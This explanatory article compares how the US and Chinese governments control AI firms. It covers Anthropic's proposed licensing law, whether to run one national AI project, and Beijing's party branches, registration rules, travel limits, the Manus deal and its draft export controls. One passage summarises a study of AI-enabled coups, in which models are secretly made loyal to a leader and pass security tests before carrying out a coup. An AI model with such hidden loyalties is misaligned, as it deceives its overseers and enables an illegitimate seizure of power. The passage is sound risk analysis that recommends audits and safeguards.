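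In June, Amodei said that Anthropic had long concentrated on modest measures, such as transparency laws and export controls, because nothing stronger had seemed possible. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a framework for legislation, then proposed letting the government block the release of models that posed a significant risk of catastrophe. The November proposal would extend this power to training and internal use, because a company could use a dangerous model for its own research without selling it.

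Amodei's law would stop companies from refusing testing and, in some cases, from continuing to train a model. It would not make them help with surveillance or autonomous weapons. It would also strengthen Washington's ability to withhold AI from China, because Amodei wants to stop shipments of chips and chipmaking equipment to China and block remote access from there to data centres. He argues that this would protect the American lead, giving companies time to be careful. He rejects a complete pause, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

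A government could abuse the power to block models. If Lin was right that officials punished Anthropic for criticising them, officials with this power could punish the next critic by declaring its model unsafe. Anthropic warns in its framework against giving regulators too much power. Letting licensed outsiders run the tests, publishing the limits in advance and giving companies a right of appeal would all help.

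The other essay, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, is by Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman. They propose a starting point for shared safety standards, want to limit how capable superintelligence becomes compared with people, and argue that competition helps prevent a concentration of power. The essay is a statement of principles rather than a draft law, and it does not name a regulator to enforce the standards.

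Neither essay has produced legislation yet. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that Amodei's proposals were received coolly outside Anthropic. Republicans in Congress have mostly followed Trump in opposing new rules. But Democrats will control both chambers from January, and *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reports that their leaders have joined calls for a bill. Trump could veto a bill, and overriding him would require a two-thirds majority in each chamber.

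David Sacks had attacked a similar plan in August. Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026) quotes him calling it a "DMV for AI", after the offices where American drivers queue for their licences. He said regulators take years to approve new drugs and aircraft, and that China would win if AI models had to wait for approval too. He also accused Anthropic of seeking regulatory capture, in which established companies shape the rules to suit themselves.

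The argument about China is stronger the longer the tests take. A 30-day test would use up about a seventh of the seven-month American lead, while a year-long approval process would use up all of it. The proposed waiting period applies only to using a model to improve later ones, so it need not delay sales. But it would slow work on those later models, and China would not have to follow the same rule.

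### One project or several companies

Some people want the government to bring the most advanced AI work into a single project, as it did with the atomic bomb. In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner argued that no start-up could protect superintelligence from foreign spies, and that private executives should not command anything so powerful. He preferred a government chain of command, with its established checks and balances.

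Amodei shares some of this concern about companies, including his own. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, he listed AI companies among the groups that might abuse powerful AI, since they control data centres and the best models, and some can influence many millions of users every day. He now argues that voluntary commitments are not enough, because the public could be in danger if even one company broke them.

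In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar explain how control of AI could let a small group, or even one person, seize power in a democracy. A president could replace soldiers and officials with AI that obeyed only the president. The head of an AI project could secretly make its models loyal to himself, so that military robots would pass every security test and later carry out a coup on his orders. Or a few insiders could keep the best AI for planning, hacking and weapons design to themselves, and use it to gain power until nobody could stop them.

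A single project would make all of these easier. If the army buys AI from several companies, a secret loyalty in one company's models does not affect all of the army's weapons, and competitors with equally good AI can help look for it. If one project supplies everything, outsiders have no comparable AI to check its work with. The government would also be supervising a project it ran itself.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar want companies to be supervised, since a chief executive could plot a coup too. They recommend more government oversight, audits for secret loyalties, and access to the best models for several institutions. They also want developers to make and enforce rules against this kind of misuse, for example by training AI to refuse to help with a coup.

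Such training may conflict with the September ruling in the Anthropic case, because it builds in a restriction of the kind that Katsas called manipulation. A coup is illegal, so a Pentagon that asks only for lawful uses could accept this restriction in principle. But in a crisis, the AI would have to judge whether an order was lawful, and the Pentagon does not want a supplier's product to make that judgement.

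Having more AI companies increases both the number of people who might try to seize power and the number who could stop them. Suppose each of five companies has a 2 per cent chance of having a leader who makes the attempt. The chance that at least one does is about 10 per cent, compared with 2 per cent for a single project. If the other companies help to defeat nine in ten attempts, the chance of a successful takeover falls to about 1 per cent, whereas nobody may be able to stop the leader of a single project. On these figures, having several companies is safer if they can stop at least four-fifths of attempts. Stopping an attempt would be much harder if that leader's company were far ahead of the others.

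If the government ran a single AI project, the president could cut off Brazil without any company's agreement, and no company would lose sales and lobby to restore them. Officials would decide which allies received the best models. *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), an essay from Forethought, tentatively concludes that centralising AI development would be a mistake, mainly because it would concentrate power. The effect of centralisation on the race with China is less clear. Ending competition at home might leave more time for safety, but a project openly run by the American government might also frighten Beijing into moving faster.

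Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, objects even to government control that falls well short of a single project. In *Permissionless Innovation* (2014), he argued that people should be free to try new technologies unless someone can make a strong case that they will do serious harm. After the June order against Anthropic, he and Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute criticised the escalation of government intervention, according to R Street Institute's *Anthropic model takedown fuels warning of 'ad hoc' AI regulation* (2026). They said that even people who disagreed with Anthropic about regulation should be concerned.

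The events of 2026 support Thierer's objection to improvised rules. Within four months, the government used procurement law and then export law against Anthropic, and OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 at the government's request. No published rule set out what either company had to do to avoid this treatment.

But officials did all this without a federal law on the safety of frontier models, through informal pressure and powers that Congress had written for other purposes. A narrow law might restrain them more, for example by letting a company release a model if the regulator misses a 30-day deadline. The wording would matter a great deal, since two courts reached opposite results on the same restrictions on Claude in 2026 under different definitions of a supply chain risk.

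## How the Chinese state controls its AI firms

Private companies make most of China's leading AI models, as they do in America, but the Chinese government has directed the industry for longer. In 2017 the State Council, China's cabinet, published a plan for the country to lead the world in AI by 2030, and ministries, local governments and state banks have since worked towards it. In a *Foreign Affairs* essay, carried in Chinese by 虎嗅网, Ferguson, Klaassen and Schmidt point out that the American lead grew out of private capital, light regulation and improvised export controls.

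### Party branches, state shares and registration

The Communist Party influences companies from inside as well as from outside. Its constitution requires a branch in any organisation with at least three party members, and Chinese law obliges companies to support the branch's work. In state-owned firms, the party committee considers major decisions before the board does. In private firms, its formal powers are weaker, and it mainly passes on party policy and keeps officials informed.

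A small shareholding can give the state a vote on a company's board. In April 2021 state investors, including a fund controlled by the internet regulator, took 1 per cent of the main Chinese subsidiary of ByteDance, the company behind TikTok. They also got the right to appoint one of the subsidiary's three directors, which an ordinary investor would not get with a 1 per cent stake. ByteDance says the stake has no bearing on its business outside China. The other two directors can outvote the state's appointee, but few companies would want to overrule the regulator that licenses their products.

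Companies must register a chatbot with the Cyberspace Administration of China before offering it to the Chinese public. Under rules in force since August 2023, the developer tests its model and files the results. An official standard requires, for example, that the model refuse at least 95 per cent of a set of forbidden questions. The regulator had registered 302 services by the end of 2024.

These rules cover services inside China, so they do not stop a company from publishing a model's parameters for foreigners to download. The rules still affect foreign users, because a downloaded model keeps much of the behavior it learned in training. In September 2025, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation reported that DeepSeek's models repeated misleading Communist Party narratives four times as often as the American models it tested.

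### Intelligence laws and the military

The National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations and citizens to support intelligence work. The Data Security Law of 2021 requires companies to cooperate when the police or security agencies need data for national security or a criminal investigation. A company that stores foreigners' prompts in China would therefore have little legal basis for withholding them from the state.

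Under military–civil fusion, a national strategy since 2015, the government tries to make civilian technology available to the armed forces. It opens military contracts to private firms and encourages companies, universities and military laboratories to work together. Pavel and colleagues described a hypothetical future in which military–civil fusion let Chinese organisations share one large computing system and surprise the world with a breakthrough. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology found in 2025 that state-owned defence companies and research institutes still won the most AI contracts from the Chinese military, although many younger private firms had won some.

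### Money, computing power and chips

The state also pays for much of what AI companies need. In January 2025 it set up an AI investment fund of 60 billion yuan, about $8 billion, and several cities give start-ups vouchers for computing time. Companies that rely on this support have more to lose by displeasing officials. The money can also carry conditions. Reuters reported in November 2025 that the government had told state-funded data centres to use only Chinese chips, and to remove foreign ones if construction was less than 30 per cent complete.

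Officials more often advise private companies than publish a ban, so they can tighten or relax restrictions without changing any law. According to ACS's *China restricts travel of AI experts amid tech war*, Trump said in 2026 that Beijing had broadly refused to let Chinese companies buy Nvidia's H200 chip because "they want to develop their own". This is an American account of Chinese policy, but it is consistent with Chinese chipmakers now having 41 per cent of the domestic market for AI chips, according to figures from the research company IDC cited in The Decoder's *China reportedly now requires top AI researchers to get permission*. American export controls also explain some of that share.

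Companies cannot always follow officials' advice. The *Financial Times* reported in August 2025 that officials had encouraged DeepSeek to train its next model on Huawei chips. After repeated technical failures, DeepSeek reportedly went back to Nvidia chips for training and used Huawei's only to run the model.

### Limits on travel

In March 2025 officials reportedly advised AI executives not to visit the United States. By May 2026, according to *China expands travel curbs to top AI talent at private firms*, a Bloomberg report in the Straits Times, leading AI staff at companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek needed official approval to travel abroad. Officials choose whom to restrict by their importance to the country rather than simply by rank or employer, and it is unclear how many people are affected.

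On 28 September Bloomberg reported that the spouses and children of some AI and chip executives also needed approval, even for short trips abroad, according to InternetUA's *Побоюються витоку технологій. Влада Китаю обмежує виїзд із країни фахівцям* (2026). Both Bloomberg reports rely on unnamed sources, and no Chinese ministry appears to have confirmed them. The legal basis may be clearer. *愈管愈寬！中國AI與半導體人才出境管控 傳家人短期旅遊都須上報審批* (吳, 2026) reports that State Council rules in force since 15 September let the authorities stop people from leaving if they might endanger China's industrial or technological security.

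The limits make it harder for experienced engineers to take knowledge abroad, but they may also push ambitious ones to leave early, before officials consider them important. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, told ACS that China had done very well at bringing talented people home, but that their returns might now be "one way journeys".

### Meta's purchase of Manus

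The Manus case is much better documented, because the regulator announced its decision and both companies responded. Manus makes an AI agent, software that carries out tasks such as research and coding with little supervision. Thubron reports in *China blocks Meta's $2 billion Manus deal over national security concerns* that Manus's parent company, Butterfly Effect, started in China and moved its headquarters to Singapore, but kept engineers in Beijing and Wuhan. Meta bought Manus in December 2025 for more than $2 billion.

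Chinese regulators began reviewing Meta's deal to acquire the AI startup Manus in January 2026. In March they reportedly barred Manus's chief executive, Xiao Hong, and its chief scientist, Ji Yichao, from leaving China. In April the National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency, prohibited the deal and ordered the companies to cancel it. Meta said on 27 April that the deal had "complied fully with applicable law", according to NPR's *China blocks Meta from acquiring AI startup Manus* (2026).

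The deal had already closed, and a person briefed on the decision told the *Financial Times* that it would be hard to undo. This person saw the order mainly as a warning to others and a way to gain leverage before a summit between Xi and Trump, according to The Decoder's *China blocks Meta's $2 billion acquisition of AI startup Manus*. But the companies complied, and by 12 June Meta had cut its operational and data-sharing ties with Manus, according to *Meta unwinds Manus AI deal after China order, signaling tighter global scrutiny* (Lee, 2026). *Manus splits from Meta after China orders reversal of $2bn deal* (2026) reports that Manus announced on 11 August that it was becoming independent again and that some users might lose their data.

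Beijing claimed authority over Manus, a Singapore company, because Chinese teams had built its technology in China. IBTimes UK's *How China Stopped Meta's $2B+ Manus AI Deal* quotes the consultant Duncan Clark as saying founders will now know that "if you start in China, you stay in China". Regulators also had two founders and many engineers within reach, and would probably have found it harder to control a company whose staff had all left the country. Beijing has reportedly told Moonshot, StepFun and ByteDance to get approval before accepting American investment, which would let it intervene before a deal closes.

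### From the July talks to the October draft

In July 2026 Reuters reported that Beijing might restrict foreign use of the most advanced Chinese models. The report, carried by the Straits Times as *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026), cites three unnamed people who described a month of meetings in which the commerce ministry discussed limits with Alibaba, ByteDance, Z.ai and other firms. The limits might cover open and closed models, including unreleased ones. Two of the people said officials were deeply worried that Washington might use Anthropic's Mythos against China. The ministry and the three named companies did not comment.

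On 16 October the commerce and science ministries published a draft that would add 23 AI technologies to China's list of controlled exports. The Beijing law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal's *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026) counts six that companies could not export at all, including some AI for writing malware, and 17 that would need a licence. A large model's core technology, including its parameters, would need a licence if the model met any one of three conditions:

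- its developer used at least 10^26 calculations to train it;
- it had at least 2 trillion parameters;
- it ranked among the world's top ten on a measure such as performance, use or safety.

ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) notes that the largest Chinese training runs have used only about a fifth of the computing power threshold in the first condition. But four Chinese models, including Kimi K3, already have more than 2 trillion parameters. The ranking condition could cover many more, because the draft does not say whose rankings count, and a top-ten place on one measure might be enough.

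A model's training data could also subject it to export controls. Models trained on what Chinese law calls "core data" could not leave the country. Those trained on "important data", a less sensitive class, would need a licence unless the data was lawfully public or made up no more than 0.1 per cent of the total and the developer met other safety conditions. A company could therefore need permission to export even a fairly weak model.

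In answers reproduced in IT之家's *商务部回应《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》拟增列人工智能等技术* (2026), the commerce ministry explained how the treatment of a restricted model would depend on the way it reached the foreign user.

| How the model reaches a foreign user | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| Through an app, a website or a connection to the company's servers | No export control |
| As a copy on the customer's own servers abroad | Licence needed |
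| From the Chinese company's own cloud abroad | Automatic licence available |
| As a new open-weight release | Automatic licence available |
| As parameters that are already public | No export control |

Under China's draft export controls, a bank in Jakarta could use a closed Chinese model through the cloud without a licence, but would need one for a private copy. Beijing could cut off the cloud service but could not easily take back the copy, so the draft would steer customers towards the option that gives China more leverage, whether or not officials intended this. According to Global Times' *China’s proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety*, the ministry's stated aims are to prevent misuse and keep AI under human control.

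The list was still a draft on 17 November, but companies have had to register exports of these technologies since 16 October. They must register before transferring the technology abroad, licensing it to foreigners or letting its Chinese owner come under foreign control. ChinaTalk explains that the ownership requirement would let Beijing stop a deal like Meta's under export law, even if the company had moved its headquarters abroad.

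A social media account affiliated with Chinese state television said on 22 October that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and completed open releases and foreign licensing. The account also said that officials began preparing the draft in the first half of the year and consulted leading companies, according to etnet's *【ＡＩ】玉淵譚天：DeepSeek及MiniMax已完成開源和海外授權使用* (2026). This supports Reuters' report of the talks, though the draft leaves foreigners far more access than Reuters suggested it might.

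### Why Chinese firms give models away

Most Chinese AI developers publish the parameters of their models, and The News International's *China may restrict access to its most advanced AI models* (2026) describes this as the strategy that made them global companies. The strategy is puzzling for a state that wants control, because Beijing can't recall a published model. Each release also makes it harder for Washington to use access to AI as a threat.

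The simplest explanation for why Chinese firms publish their models is commercial. They entered foreign markets with weaker models than their American competitors, and many foreign businesses would hesitate to send their data to China but can run a published model on their own computers. ChinaTalk argues that the firms gave up revenue in return for trust, wide use and recognition. Publishing also saved scarce chips, since foreigners who download a model supply the computing power. Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai publish some models and keep others closed, which fits a business decision better than a state order.

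The government has also encouraged openness. Its 2017 plan made open source one of four basic principles, and the October draft would allow almost immediate approval of open releases. Widely used Chinese models bring China influence, and The American Conservative's *Beijing Wants to Lock Down AI. Washington Should Open It Up* argues that China would lose this influence by restricting them. But companies already want to release their models openly, so official support is weak evidence that the state caused them to do it.

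Regulators who could undo Meta's purchase of Manus could surely have told a few well-known companies to stop publishing models, although they may have had no suitable rule for doing so. The 2023 registration system applies to services inside China, and anyone can copy a model within hours of its publication. Regulators also do not know everything companies do. InternetUA cites a Gizmodo report from September that the internet regulator was checking whether DeepSeek and Moonshot had passed users' queries to Claude, which would mean that private companies were sending Chinese users' data to an American company.

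Most likely, companies published models for business reasons and officials liked the results. Mythos then gave officials a clear example of how dangerous a model could be, and Chinese models became good enough to be worth protecting.

The final rules should help show how much each explanation matters. If Beijing keeps approving open releases automatically and companies close their best models anyway, the commercial explanation will look stronger. If officials allow private copies for friendly governments but not for others, they will be using exports as a foreign policy tool. The commerce ministry has already promised easier exports to members of the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, China's counterpart to Pax Silica.

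If officials stop companies from publishing models they want to publish, the earlier releases probably owed a lot to the lack of a rule. A rush of releases before the draft becomes final would support the same conclusion, and ChinaTalk says the draft gives companies a reason to hurry out large models. Chinese legal experts proposed in May that the most sensitive models should never be public, The Straits Times reports, citing a summary in an official court journal.

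Even an automatic licence gives the state more control, because officials could start refusing licences later. If they did, foreign users would keep the copies they had, but these would soon be out of date. Shivam (2026) writes in *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* that the controls could leave Indian businesses that use models from companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba uncertain about future releases.

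### Evidence of coercion and espionage abroad

There appears to be no public case of Beijing cutting off a country's access to Chinese AI to win a concession, but it has used export rules to block a foreign demand. In 2020, after the first Trump administration threatened to ban TikTok unless an American company bought its US business, China added algorithms to its export control list, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech*. This gave Beijing a say over any sale that included TikTok's recommendation system. Beijing pressured Washington more successfully in 2025, using rare earths rather than AI.

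There is good evidence that the Chinese state spies through computer networks, but much less evidence that AI companies help it. The Chinese hackers whom Anthropic caught in 2025 were using Claude, so they did not need a Chinese company's model. In April 2025 South Korea's data protection authority found that DeepSeek had sent prompts to a ByteDance affiliate in China without users' consent, but this does not show that an intelligence agency saw them.

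An unnamed senior American official told Reuters in June 2025 that DeepSeek had willingly supported China's military and intelligence operations. The official published no evidence that outsiders could check. American officials also have reason to portray a Chinese competitor as dangerous, although they may have evidence that they cannot release.

The most direct evidence concerns GoLaxy, a lesser-known Chinese AI company. In August 2025 researchers at Vanderbilt University described leaked documents in which GoLaxy appeared to use AI for propaganda in Hong Kong and Taiwan, and to collect information on members of the US Congress. GoLaxy denied running such operations. Even if the documents are accurate, they do not show that DeepSeek or Alibaba runs similar ones.

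The risk to foreigners who use Chinese AI depends heavily on how they use it. An app that stores prompts in China exposes those prompts to Chinese intelligence law. If a hospital runs a model on its own offline computers, no data goes to China, though the model might still contain a hidden flaw.

### China and the United States compared

The United States can withhold more AI than China can. It has the best models and controls sales of the best chips, and in June 2026 it made a company switch off a frontier model within hours. Chinese companies have too few chips to serve much of the world through the cloud, and Beijing can't withdraw the models they have already published. But if China gained the lead and enough chips, the export system it is now building would let it restrict access to future models much as Washington can.

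Chinese companies have less power than American ones to refuse their government. Anthropic turned down the Pentagon, sued it twice and won once, and it still sells Claude with both restrictions in place. No leading Chinese AI company appears to have publicly refused a similar demand. Manus could not have fought its case in court the same way, because Chinese law makes the decision of a foreign investment security review final. Public criticism of the authorities can also hurt a company. In November 2020, regulators halted a share sale worth more than $34 billion by the payments company Ant Group, days after its founder, Jack Ma, criticised them in a speech.

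Chinese companies can still bargain in private. Two lawyers quoted in the state-media account said the October draft reflected several of the companies' concerns. DeepSeek apparently kept training on Nvidia chips after officials encouraged it to use Huawei's. Foreign governments see very little of this bargaining, so they cannot tell how often Chinese companies get their way.

For now, Chinese companies publish many of their best models, while the leading American companies mostly sell access to theirs. China's advantage in sharing models depends on whether its companies keep publishing and Beijing keeps allowing it. The Chinese and American governments have both begun to offer more to countries that join their AI coalitions.

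China still controls its AI firms more than the United States does, but the gap has narrowed. In 2026 both governments restricted AI exports, used informal pressure and intervened in private companies' business. The larger difference is that people in the United States can contest what the government does. After the June order, members of Congress demanded explanations, a customer sued, and reporters described the commerce secretary's letter. In November voters gave the other party control of Congress. China's travel limits became public because unnamed sources told foreign journalists about them, and Chinese voters cannot remove the officials who imposed them.

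American checks are slow and often fail. The customer dropped its case before any court ruled on the June order, and an appeals court upheld one of the Pentagon's actions against Anthropic. In 2008 a court that met in secret rejected Yahoo's challenge to surveillance of foreigners' accounts. These checks also mainly serve Americans. A Brazilian hospital cut off from American AI would need an American company, customer or politician to take up its cause. Still, it would have a better chance of learning the reason and getting the decision reversed than if Beijing had cut it off.
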